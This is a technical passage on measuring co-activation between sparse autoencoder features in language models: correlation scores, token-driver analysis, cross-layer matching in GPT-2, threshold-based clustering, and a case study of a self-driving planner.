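*motifDiverge* (2014), a method for comparing DNA sequences, uses an equivalent bound. For A and B, the lowest possible phi is −0.003, so if they never fired together, phi would look like zero on a heat map. The evidence against independence would still be strong, because independent features would be expected to share 10 tokens and would share none in only about one in 20,000 samples. Phi doesn't reflect this because it measures the size of an association, not how certain it is.

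Phi can be noticeably negative when features fire often. For example, two features that each fire in 40% of blocks, but never in the same block, have a phi of −0.67.

Most methods that build a co-activation graph leave out negative edges. The graph is meant to group features that fire together, and an edge between two features that tend not to fire on the same tokens would pull them into one group. Common clustering methods also treat an edge weight as a strength of attraction, so a negative weight has little meaning in them. *ISBC* (2026), which turns text embeddings into binary codes, shows negative links between code units in its graph but clusters only on the positive ones.

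NMI does not distinguish positive from negative association. Two features that each fire in half of all blocks but never in the same one have an NMI of 1, the same as two identical features. Two rare features that never fire together have an NMI near zero, so the problem mostly affects frequent features and long units of text. Adding an edge only when lift is above 1 excludes negatively associated pairs.

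Dropping negative edges also discards information. A graph of positive per-token links will not directly connect features that split one concept between them, such as Chanin and colleagues' lowercase "l" and capital "L" features. Finding these requires another measure, such as decoder similarity, or counting co-activation over spans longer than one token.

### Firing records against activation strengths

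All of the scores so far treat a feature as either on or off. Pearson correlation can also use the activation strengths themselves. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the strengths of two features on token $t$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2 \sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all tokens, including the zeros. Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the averages. For sparse features the averages are tiny, so the two usually agree closely. Applied to the ones and zeros of A and B, cosine gives 0.285 and Pearson gives 0.283. (This cosine compares activations over many tokens and is unrelated to the cosine between decoder directions.)

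Recording only whether each feature fired loses the proportions in which features combine. Suppose two features fire on the same 1,000 of a million tokens, with strengths of 3 and 1 on half of those tokens and 1 and 3 on the other half. Phi is 1, as it would be for duplicate features, while the Pearson correlation of their strengths is 0.60. Within the 1,000 tokens, the correlation is −1, because each feature is strong when the other is weak. The full-corpus correlation doesn't show this because the 999,000 tokens where neither feature fires raise it. A pair like the "some of" and "all of" features in Gemma-2-2b needs a separate calculation on the tokens where both fire.

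Using activation strengths brings a different problem. The sums are made up of products and squares, so a few strong activations can dominate them. Suppose two features each fire with strength 1 on 1,000 separate tokens, and both fire with strength 50 on 5 other tokens. The sum of the products is 5 × 2,500 = 12,500, and the sum of squares for each feature is 12,500 + 1,000 = 13,500. Pearson correlation is about 0.93, although only 5 of each feature's 1,005 firings are shared and phi is 0.004. A start-of-text marker or repeated boilerplate could produce this pattern.

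Both results are correct, since the features do share their strongest activations. But the correlation of 0.93 depends on five tokens, and a reader could mistake it for a relationship that holds across the corpus. Computing both scores takes little compute and helps identify such cases, because a pair with a high Pearson correlation and a phi near zero almost always gets its correlation from a few strong activations. A researcher can also cap each feature's strengths, for example at the 99th percentile of its positive values, though this still leaves many strong values if the repeated text makes up more than 1% of the firings.

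The choice between binary records and activation strengths also affects how much weak activations count. A binary record counts a firing just above the cutoff as much as the strongest one, while a Pearson correlation of strengths hardly counts it at all.

### Matching features across the layers of GPT-2

The same scores can compare features from two different SAEs, provided both process the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used them to trace how features change from one layer of GPT-2 Small to the next. They used an SAE with 24,576 features for each of the model's 12 layers, which gives about 6.6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile through the model and kept running totals for each pair, because they would have had to store about 3 trillion numbers to keep all the activations.

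They computed Pearson correlation on strengths and three scores on fired/not-fired records. Because the largest activation varies greatly from feature to feature, they counted a feature as firing when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. One of the three scores was Jaccard. The other two are conditional probabilities:

- Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later feature also fires.
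- Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier feature also fires.

If B were in the earlier layer and A in the later one, sufficiency would be 0.90 and necessity 0.09. The overlap coefficient is always the larger of the two, so it doesn't show which feature contains the other.

A person searched interactively for the Pearson correlation above which a feature would count as having passed through to the next layer. They looked at pairs of features near a given correlation, judged from automatically written descriptions whether the two meant the same thing, and raised or lowered the correlation accordingly, arriving at a cutoff of 0.95. Features for panic formed a chain from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between consecutive layers. At each layer, however, more than half of the features had no such match, and in later layers the share rose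 to 80%.

These percentages overstate how many features disappear. Suppose a feature in one layer splits into two in the next, and each matches the original's activations on tokens that carry half of its squared activation. The original's correlation with each is then about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, by the same arithmetic that limits phi. To reach 0.95, a descendant must carry about 90% of the original's squared activation. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that missing features may have split or merged. They also searched the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no evidence of the missing features there.

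Necessity and sufficiency produced the connections that were easiest to interpret. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia was connected to two layer-1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Both had a necessity of at least 0.999, which resembles a logical AND. But high necessity alone doesn't establish an AND, because an earlier feature that fires on every token has a necessity of 1 for every later feature. The later feature must also fire whenever both earlier ones do.

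The high scores were sometimes more reliable than the features' automatic labels. One pair had a correlation of 0.99, although the feature in the earlier layer was labeled as padding and the one in the next layer as flat objects. The earlier feature actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads".

To check whether the sample was large enough, the team recomputed the Pearson correlations with 100 million tokens, and the scores changed by an average of only 0.0002. This suggests that the matrix as a whole is stable, but most of its entries are near zero at either sample size, so the average is weak evidence about the few pairs above a cutoff. The team also warns that correlations based on fewer than about ten shared tokens may be spurious.

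They also switched off earlier features one at a time and measured the change in the later ones. For all four measures, pairs with higher scores showed larger average effects, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard. This method misses some causes, because if two earlier features can each trigger the later one, switching off only one may change nothing.

Early results from comparing decoder directions across layers were unpromising, perhaps because the directions a model uses for a concept shift gradually from layer to layer. The comparison works better between SAEs trained on the same layer. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared the decoder directions of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Two features for the word "with" had a decoder cosine of 0.99, while no feature in the smaller SAE had a cosine above 0.35 with the larger SAE's feature for "make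 sure". They report that for similar features, decoder cosine correlates highly with a cosine computed on activations and takes much less compute. This finding doesn't establish how the two measures compare for features with dissimilar directions that often fire together.

Later work allows partial matches between features instead of a yes-or-no match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and spreads each feature's activation over several possible counterparts in the other SAE. In one example, two features both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about family, the method matched 98.75% of one feature's activation, measured by an energy weight, to the other, but only 54.76% in the opposite direction. A single score would miss that the first feature was almost entirely part of the second, which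 also covered material that other features in the first SAE accounted for.

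## Finding the tokens that make several features fire at once

Two features with a phi of 0.5 may represent related concepts, or they may both respond to one common word and be otherwise unrelated. To tell which, a researcher can look for shared token drivers, the tokens on which several features fire and which account for part of their correlation. The search needs only the activations and the tokens, which the program that counts co-firings already reads.

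### A table of features against tokens

The starting point is a table with one row per feature and one column per token type, meaning an entry in the model's vocabulary as opposed to one occurrence of it in a text. Each cell holds the feature's mean activation over all occurrences of that token type, including those where the feature is silent:

$$\bar f_{i,v} = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{t\,:\,\text{token}(t)=v} f_i(x_t)$$

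Here $N_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in the sample. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked tokens by this quantity for features that seemed to represent reasoning. For an SAE with 24,576 features and a vocabulary of 50,000, a table of every feature against every token has about 1.2 billion cells, but a table for a group of 20 features has a million.

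Take a hypothetical group of four features that an automatic labeller has described as cooking instructions, polite requests, numbered steps and kitchen equipment. Part of their table, turned on its side, might look like this:

| Token | Occurrences | Instructions | Requests | Steps | Equipment | Features with a mean above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start-of-text marker | 1,000 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
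| "add" | 400 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| "pan" | 250 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| "please" | 300 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| "Step" | 200 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| "kindly" | 2 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

The next step is to list each feature's top tokens and find the tokens that appear on every list. With the top two tokens per feature, only the start marker is on all four lists. This method drops a token that is missing from even one list, so it is better to rank tokens by how many of the group's features they activate, as in the last column. The start marker ranks first, and "add" and "pan" each activate two features.

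The ranking is more reliable with a minimum count, since "kindly" tops the list for polite requests with only two occurrences. Ma and colleagues required at least three occurrences for two-token sequences and two for three-token sequences. The ranking also needs a comparison with features outside the group, because a token that activates all four of these features and half of the rest of the SAE gives little information about this group.

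A mean activation of 3 can come from a feature that always fires at 3 or one that fires at 6 half the time. It therefore helps to keep a second table of firing rates and to record, for each pair of features, what share of their co-firings falls on each token.

### How many tokens a feature responds to

Some features respond to one word and others to thousands. Gao and colleagues summarised this in 2024 with what they call the effective number of tokens. For feature $i$, let $A_{i,v}$ be its average squared activation on token $v$, and let $\tilde A_{i,v}$ be the same values divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Then

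$$m_i = \exp\left(-\sum_v \tilde A_{i,v}\log \tilde A_{i,v}\right)$$

(The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give values below 1.) A feature that responds equally to $k$ tokens has $m_i = k$. If the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $m_i$ is about 2.8.

Gao and colleagues arrived at this measure while checking whether features fall into separate subspaces. They decomposed the encoder weight matrix, sorted the features by which of its main directions they used, and found two loosely separated sets. About 25% of the features mostly used one quarter of the dimensions, and all of those features responded to fewer than 100 effective tokens. The other 75% mostly used the remaining dimensions, and some responded to as many as 1,000.

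Later work complicates this split between token-specific and broad features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* calls a GPT-2 SAE feature stable if a similar feature appears in at least 95% of SAEs trained from other random starting points, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. Both classes include low-diversity and high-diversity features. The stable ones range from single words and tight sets of synonyms to concepts that text can express in many ways, while the unstable ones range from punctuation and formatting to fragments of words. A feature that fires on few distinct tokens may therefore be a clean feature for one word or an accidental feature for a few letters.

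The two papers also measure token diversity differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* takes the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires, so frequent tokens count for more, while Gao and colleagues average within each token type first. Suppose a feature fires with the same strength on all 990 occurrences of one word and on ten other words that occur once each. Gao and colleagues' formula gives 11 effective tokens, while the exponential of the entropy of its firings is about 1.1. The count weighted by firings is more useful for finding tokens that make several features fire, because a word that occurs once can contribute at most one co-firing.

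### Splitting the covariance by token

The table shows which tokens two features share, and a standard identity from statistics shows how much of their correlation those tokens explain. If $x$ and $y$ are the records of two features and $\pi_v$ is the share of all tokens that belong to type $v$, then

$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \underbrace{\sum_v \pi_v\,\text{Cov}_v(x,y)}_{\text{within token types}} + \underbrace{\sum_v \pi_v(\bar x_v-\bar x)(\bar y_v-\bar y)}_{\text{between token types}}$$

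The between part is positive when the two features tend to fire on the same vocabulary tokens. The within part is positive when, among occurrences of the same token, the features tend to fire in the same contexts. Dividing both parts by the product of the features' standard deviations splits phi, or a Pearson correlation, in the same way.

Suppose a token occurs 10,000 times in a sample of a million. Two features each fire on half of its occurrences, independently of each other, and nowhere else. Each feature has a firing rate of 0.005, and both fire on 2,500 tokens, a share of 0.0025. Phi is therefore

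$$\phi = \frac{0.0025 - 0.005^2}{0.005 \times 0.995} = \frac{0.002475}{0.004975} \approx 0.50$$

Both features fire on a quarter of the token's occurrences, which is what chance predicts (0.5 × 0.5), so phi within the token is 0. The within-token part of the covariance is therefore zero, and the between-token part is the entire 0.002475. Most thresholds would put this pair in one group because its overall lift is 100 and its overall phi is 0.50, even though the two features fire independently on the token itself.

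The rarity of the token makes hardly any difference. If each feature fires on a share $a$ of the token's occurrences, independently and nowhere else, then

$$\phi = \frac{a(1-\pi_v)}{1-a\,\pi_v} \approx a$$

A token that occurs 100 times in a million would also produce a phi of about 0.50. Phi falls when each feature also fires on tokens where the other does not. With 5,000 such tokens for each feature, phi would fall to 0.24.

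Keeping the same firing rates and changing only how the features divide up the token's occurrences gives three very different pairs:

| How the two features fire on the token | Phi within the token | Between part of phi | Within part of phi | Overall phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| on the same 5,000 occurrences | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| never on the same occurrence | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.005 |

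In the last row, the features might represent two senses of one word. The overall phi is near zero because the positive correlation from sharing a token cancels the negative correlation from firing on different senses of it, so a researcher who looked only at overall phi would miss a strong relationship.

### Does the correlation survive without the token?

The simplest check is to delete the top tokens from the table of firings and recompute the score. In the example above, neither feature fires on any remaining token, so phi is undefined and no evidence for a link is left. If each feature also fired on another 2,000 tokens, 1,000 of them shared, phi would be 0.50 with or without the top tokens, and the pair would deserve a closer look.

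The check becomes unfair if a researcher keeps deleting tokens until the correlation disappears, because almost any correlation eventually will. For example, two features that do represent cities might fire together on 50 city names, about equally often on each. Deleting one name would remove about 2% of the co-firings, and deleting all 50 would remove all of them. It is safer to fix the number of deleted tokens in advance and to choose them using different text from that used to recompute the score.

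Conditioning on token type keeps all the data. The pooled within-token correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_v \pi_v\,\text{Cov}_v(x,y)}{\sqrt{\sum_v \pi_v\,\text{Var}_v(x)\;\sum_v \pi_v\,\text{Var}_v(y)}}$$

which gives 0, 1 and −1 for the three rows of the table above. Rare tokens distort it. A token that occurs once has no variance within its type, so everything it contributes lands in the between part, and a large vocabulary contains many such tokens. Restricting the calculation to tokens with, say, 50 occurrences or more avoids the problem but drops rare words. The measure is also undefined for features that fire on every occurrence of their tokens, since there is then no variation within a type to correlate.

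Comparing tokens that have the same meaning can help show why two features fire together. Suppose they both fire on "physician". If they also fire together on "doctor", "GP" and the German "Arzt", that suggests they respond to the same concept, whereas firing together only on "physician" suggests they respond to the same string of letters. The test suits larger models better. Gao and colleagues found features in GPT-4 that respond to the same concept in several languages, and tended to find simpler features in GPT-2.

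Unlike the checks above, Ma and colleagues' test modifies the text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, and inserted a few of each feature's top tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features activated. These percentages are somewhat high because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by the strongest effect. For the remaining features, they had a language model write counterexamples, which included non-reasoning text that activated a feature and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. The insertion test can also be applied to groups. If inserting one token into unrelated text activates most of a group, that token is enough to explain why those features fire together.

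### When the token is the meaning of the group

Whether a shared token is a problem depends on what the researcher claims about the group. Clarke and colleagues' features for different uses of "how" all fire on that word, but the label "senses of *how*" still fits the group. The same is true of their cluster of features for days of the week, where the shared tokens are the names of the days. If someone labels a group "reasoning" and its features fire together because of the word "wait", that undermines the label, even though "wait" is common in reasoning text.

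Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many cases like "wait". They model an activation as a fixed cue plus variable content:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random vector of average squared length 1, spread over $k-1$ other directions. The L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than that to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Each coordinate of the content has a typical size of 0.1, so most become zero. By their theorem, at most about 5% of the content's squared length survives on average. The sparse code therefore keeps mostly the cue, which is always the same, even though the content was equally strong.

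This is a stylised model with perfect decoder directions and no training, meant to motivate the paper's tests. If it holds in real SAEs, a group of features for a rich behaviour will often share a token because the SAE has kept the token and lost much of the rest.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, automatic explanations use the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. If a group's features all fire on the same piece of a word, they are therefore less likely to reappear in another training run.

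### Start markers and one strange input

Clarke and colleagues excluded the start-of-text marker because it had distorted their grouping step. They linked features whose Jaccard similarity exceeded a threshold, and searched for the threshold at which the largest linked set had at most 200 features. In Gemma-2-2b, so many features fired on the marker that the search produced a very high threshold.

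Suppose 500 features each fire on all 1,000 start markers in a sample and on 500 other tokens of their own. Any two of them share 1,000 of 2,000 tokens, a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, so all 500 stay linked until the search raises the threshold above 0.5. But that threshold also breaks up groups unrelated to the start marker. For example, it separates two features that each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 500, because their similarity is only 0.33. Clarke and colleagues also ignored the end and padding markers in Gemma-2-2b. Their GPT-2 Small SAEs needed no such exclusion because the training data left out the start marker.

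Removing the marker does not always remove the effect of position. In GPT-2 Small SAEs, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a feature that takes a value of about 14.7 on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and much smaller values elsewhere. Outside the first and last layers, the activation vector at that position is more than ten times as long as at others. The two densest features also track position, with one growing stronger later in the text and the other earlier. Because the first token can be any word, a feature-by-token table won't reveal these position effects, but a second table with positions as columns will. Dropping the first position of every text is also a simple precaution.

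A single input can also make many rare features fire together. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a one-layer model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and one input activated 95% of these ultra-rare features. That input alone made roughly 9,300 features fire together, which gives 43 million pairs. If two of these features each fire on 50 tokens in a million and share only one of those tokens, their lift is 400 but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.01, so whether this input creates a giant group depends on the score used.

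The cause was that nearly all the ultra-rare features had almost the same encoder direction, so they detected the same thing, although their decoder directions differed widely. The author found the same encoder direction when he trained again from another random start, but he could not work out what it meant. One reader of the post suggested that these features were on their way to never firing, and that training had pushed them all towards the direction that fires least. If so, the input has no meaning worth looking for. A quick check of the encoder directions in a suspicious group would reveal this pattern.

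### Features for a single word

The extreme case of a token driver is a feature that responds to one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for these. They looked at each feature's 20 strongest activating tokens and applied three tests:

- The gap ratio, $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activation values, must be at least 0.3.
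- The same word, including its variants, must fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The token must be a complete word.

One feature that passed has a gap ratio of 0.51 and fires on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular".

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but they divide by the number of features in one layer. Across all 12 layers, it is about 0.12%. Of the 364, 331 were in layer 0, before attention has moved information between tokens. A feature there can depend only on the current token and its position, so almost all covariance between features comes from differences between token types, and conditioning on the token leaves almost none to measure.

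Single-token features hardly ever fire together (their Jaccard similarity is below 0.001), which makes sense if each responds to a different token. So when one token makes a group of features fire, the group will rarely consist of single-token features for that token. More often, it will contain features that respond to that token among other things.

The number of single-token features found depends heavily on the detection method. The activation tests found almost none in the Llama Scope SAEs, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a conversion step that changed the activation values. When they instead compared decoder directions with the model's token embeddings, they found 2,872 in the Llama-3.1-8B SAEs. This second method accepts only features above the 99th percentile of their layer, so it can never find more than about 1% of features and is a poor way to compare how common single-token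 features are.

To test whether these features matter, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the model's score for the feature's word. In 178 of 208 layers, the score fell significantly more than when they removed matched control features. In the Llama Scope SAEs, however, the word's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features. Cho and colleagues attribute this to other features carrying the same word. But removing a feature leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and that error may carry the word instead.

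A single-token feature is also weak evidence that a model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia-6.9b with SAEs trained on randomised copies of it. The randomised copies produced easily explained single-token features too, as long as each token kept a consistent embedding. Only the trained model produced features that fired on many tokens and still had an accurate explanation.

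### Grouping features by the tokens around them

The table can also be used to cluster features. Features with similar rows respond to similar tokens, even if they never fire together. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tested whether the relations between tokens add information beyond such lists. For each of 2,048 features in a GPT-2 Small SAE, they took the 30 tokens that appeared most often near strong activations and linked tokens that occurred together near those activations at least three times. They then compared these token graphs by a method that repeatedly averages each node's value with those of its neighbours, and sorted the features into ten clusters.

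To score the clusters, they labelled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture, and measured the share of features that matched their cluster's most common label.

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of letter-dominated clusters |
|---|---|---|
| token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| decoder directions | 0.754 | 0 (no such cluster) |
| token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

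Decoder-based clustering has a purity of 0.754, which equals the share of symbol features, because symbols dominate every cluster. Putting every feature in one cluster would give the same score. The graphs score only slightly higher, and their one letter-dominated cluster has 161 features, of which only about 83 are letter features. Plain token counts scored much higher, but they had an advantage because the labels come from the same top tokens. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts, and acknowledge that they tested one layer on a small artificial corpus of about 79,000 tokens.

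Comparing these graphs also differs from searching for shared drivers, because their nodes record how often a token occurs with others but not which token it is. Two features with no token in common can therefore match if their tokens combine in similar patterns, as the tokens of two programming languages might.

### The token that fires and the tokens that cause it

So far, "driver" has meant the token on which a feature fires. But a feature's activation also depends on earlier tokens, and those can be what makes it fire. Gao and colleagues describe a feature, found in earlier work, that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A feature-by-token table would list it under "stop", although it does not fire on most occurrences of that word. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a feature that fires on whatever token follows "de",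 "se" or "le". In the table it would look like a broad feature that fires on many unrelated tokens, although those three preceding words cause it to fire.

Shared causes of this kind are easy to miss. Two features that both respond to a preceding "de" will fire together on hundreds of different words, and deleting the top ten of those words will hardly lower their correlation. A second table with previous tokens as its columns would show "de", "se" and "le", but it won't help if the cause is a sentence earlier.

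Truncating a text can find the tokens that make a feature fire, however far back they are. In the method that Gao and colleagues adapted to explain features, a program shortens the text from the front to find the shortest ending that still gives at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one by one with padding to find which ones matter. It also adds padding at the front to check whether the feature depends on absolute position, since shortening a text moves its later words towards the unusual first position.

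Truncation needs many runs of the model for each firing. Attribution estimates the same thing from one forward and one backward pass. The program computes the gradient of the feature's activation at token $t$ with respect to the embedding $e_s$ of each earlier token $s$, and multiplies it by the embedding itself:

$$a_{s} = e_s \cdot \frac{\partial f_i(x_t)}{\partial e_s}$$

The result approximates how much of the activation would disappear if token $s$ contributed nothing. Gao and colleagues used the same product, activation times gradient, further downstream to find which features influence a chosen prediction. They quickly located a profanity feature in GPT-2 this way, and forcing that feature to negative values made the model swear much less. For a group of features, a researcher can compute $a_s$ at each token where several of them fire and average the scores by token type. This gives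 a second feature-by-token table, whose columns are the tokens that cause the features to fire. Intersecting the top tokens works as before.

Attribution scores are approximations that can overstate a token's effect or miss it entirely. Imagine a feature with activation $\text{ReLU}(3a + 2b - 4)$, where $a$ is 1 if "don't" is present and $b$ is 1 if "stop" is. With both words, the activation is 1, and attribution gives "don't" a score of 3 and "stop" a score of 2, but removing either word lowers the activation by only 1, to zero. If either word alone were enough to bring the feature to its maximum, as in $\min(1, a+b)$, the gradient would be zero when both are present and attribution would miss both causes. Replacing the highest-scoring tokens, first one at a time and then in pairs, and rerunning the model settles most such cases.

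## Splitting a feature set with a correlation threshold

Once every pair of features has a score, the simplest way to form groups is to build a co-activation graph, with features as nodes and scores as edge weights, and remove every edge below a correlation threshold. Features that are still connected form a group. The method is quick and involves no randomness, but a single remaining edge is enough to join two groups, even if their other members are unrelated.

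### From pair scores to groups

With $s_{ij}$ as the score of features $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ as the threshold, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute $s_{ij}$ for every pair of features that passed the firing-rate filter.
2. Keep the edge between $i$ and $j$ if $s_{ij} \ge \tau$, and delete it otherwise.
3. Start from any feature, add every feature it has an edge to, then every feature those have an edge to, and continue until nothing new turns up. The result is one connected component. Repeat from a feature outside it until every feature belongs to a component.
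4. Discard components below a minimum size, often three or four features.

Suppose five features have correlations of 0.50 (A–B), 0.38 (B–C), 0.36 (C–D) and 0.50 (D–E), and every other pair has a correlation of zero.

| Threshold | Edges kept | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| 0.37 | A–B, B–C, D–E | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |
| 0.40 | A–B, D–E | {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} |

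The result also depends on the minimum group size. With a minimum of three, only {A, B, C} survives at a threshold of 0.37 and no group survives at 0.40, although A–B and D–E are the strongest links in the data.

Raising the threshold can only remove edges, so every component at a higher threshold lies inside a single component at any lower one. A researcher can therefore find subclusters by cutting a group again at a higher threshold. This method is known as single-linkage clustering. The nesting also lets a program cover all thresholds in one run with little computation. The program sorts the edges by score, adds them from strongest to weakest, and records each time an edge joins two components. With $n$ features this can happen at most $n-1$ times, so the list of joins is short even if the graph has millions of edges.

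### How one edge joins two groups

At a threshold of 0.35, A and E end up in the same group although their correlation is zero. Only four of the ten pairs have an edge, and the average correlation within the group is 0.17, half the threshold. This effect is called chaining, and the mathematics of correlation does little to limit it. If A correlates with B and B with C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

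$$\rho_{AC} \ge \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}$$

With both correlations at 0.35, the lower bound on the correlation between A and C is −0.76, which rules out very little. A and C are certain to be positively correlated only if $\rho_{AB}^2 + \rho_{BC}^2$ exceeds 1, for example if both correlations are above 0.71, which is higher than most thresholds used in practice.

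The risk that a single edge will merge two groups grows with their size. There are 2,304 pairs between a group of 64 features and a group of 36. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, the two groups would merge about 90% of the time.

Sampling error can also determine whether a group splits, even when the model and the SAE stay the same. Suppose C and D each fire on 200 tokens in a large sample and share 72 of them, so phi is about 0.36. The shared count would vary by about 7 from one sample to the next, which changes phi by about 0.03. Nearly two in five samples would put the pair below the 0.35 threshold and split the group.

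Chaining is not always an error, though. In GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a group of eight features for the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day, and the eighth fires on day names written without a space in front. The seven hardly ever fire on the same token, so the group is connected through the eighth feature, which fires alongside each of them. A method that required an edge between every pair would miss this group. But a group connected through one hub loses any member whose link to the hub is below the threshold. Their similar group for the months lacks the SAE's feature for May, which had no edges above the threshold.

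A researcher can tell a hub-and-spoke group from an accidental chain by where the edges are. Deleting the hub disconnects all the other members from each other, whereas deleting one weak edge in an accidental chain leaves two dense groups that each make sense alone.

### Four groups in a self-driving model

Gagvani and colleagues describe the use of a threshold most completely. Their planner receives an image from a car's front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route intent (straight, left or right). It proposes 50 trajectories and picks the one it scores best. Of the SAE's 384 features, 258 passed the firing-rate filter. The team computed phi for every pair of these over the 106,360 scenes, linked the pairs with phi at or above the threshold, and discarded connected components with fewer than three features.

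| Threshold | Groups | Group sizes | Features in no group | Intent purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 97 | 100% in every group |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 130 | 96–100% |

To interpret a group, they summed its activations on each scene and took the 50 scenes with the highest totals. Intent purity is the share of those 50 scenes that have the most common route intent. At a threshold of 0.35, the group of 64 features corresponds to stopped or slow driving straight ahead, the group of 36 to slow left turns, the group of 34 to fast driving straight ahead, and the group of 27 to slow right turns. Average speed in the top scenes was about one standard deviation below the validation mean for each of the three slow groups and 0.98 standard deviations above it for the fast group.

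The team chose 0.35 because the single component at 0.20 mixed different kinds of driving, while at 0.40 the four groups remained but had fewer members. They shrank from 64 to 43 features, 36 to 27, 34 to 29, and 27 to 23. Raising the threshold can only split components, so the two new groups of three at 0.40 must be fragments of the original four. Another 33 features dropped out of the groups.

This is reasonable evidence that the four groups do not depend on the exact value of 0.35, but it covers a narrow range. The large component breaks up somewhere between 0.20 and 0.35, and the study reports no results for thresholds in between. The four groups might already be separate at 0.30, with more members.

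### Purity cannot choose the threshold

Purity was 100% for both the collapsed component at 0.20 and the four groups at 0.35, and slightly lower at 0.40. Choosing the threshold with the best purity would therefore not favor four groups over one.

The measure is insensitive because it uses only 50 of the 106,360 scenes. If the scenes with the highest totals are all straight driving, a component that also contains every left-turn and right-turn feature still gets a perfect score. The accuracy figures that Gagvani and colleagues report also imply that between about 78% and 89% of all scenes are straight driving, so 50 randomly chosen scenes would already have a purity in that range.

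A measure that uses all the scenes works better, and the study contains one. The team assigned every scene to the group with the highest average activation, and gave each group the route intent that was most common among its scenes. The resulting labels matched the true intent in 98.3% of scenes, with 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Labelling every scene "straight" would score between 78% and 89%, which is also what the single component at 0.20 would get, because it can only give one answer. The comparison would have separated the two thresholds where purity could not, but the team reports the accuracy only for 0.35. (The average of the three per-class accuracies is 93.0%, against 33.3% for always answering "straight", and is the fairer summary of a dataset this lopsided.)

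The 98.3% is less surprising given that the route intent was one of the planner's inputs. Speed was also an input, because the planner receives the car's past motion, which includes its velocity. The planner encodes the intent and past motion as a vector, updates it with information from the image, and passes it to the part that proposes trajectories. The SAE takes this vector as input. Gagvani and colleagues used neither signal to build the groups, but the groups recover information that the planner had already encoded in the vector.

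In a follow-up experiment, the researchers measured how much of the vector comes from these inputs. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route intents and two standard driving histories, one stopped and one cruising. Intent, history and the interaction between them accounted for 67% of the variance in the features' activations. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about 33%. The percentages depend on this artificial mix of inputs, but the image clearly affects the features. The experiment doesn't show whether it also affects the groups. A group that fired on red lights or pedestrians, regardless of route and speed, would be better evidence that co-activation finds something the researchers had not supplied.

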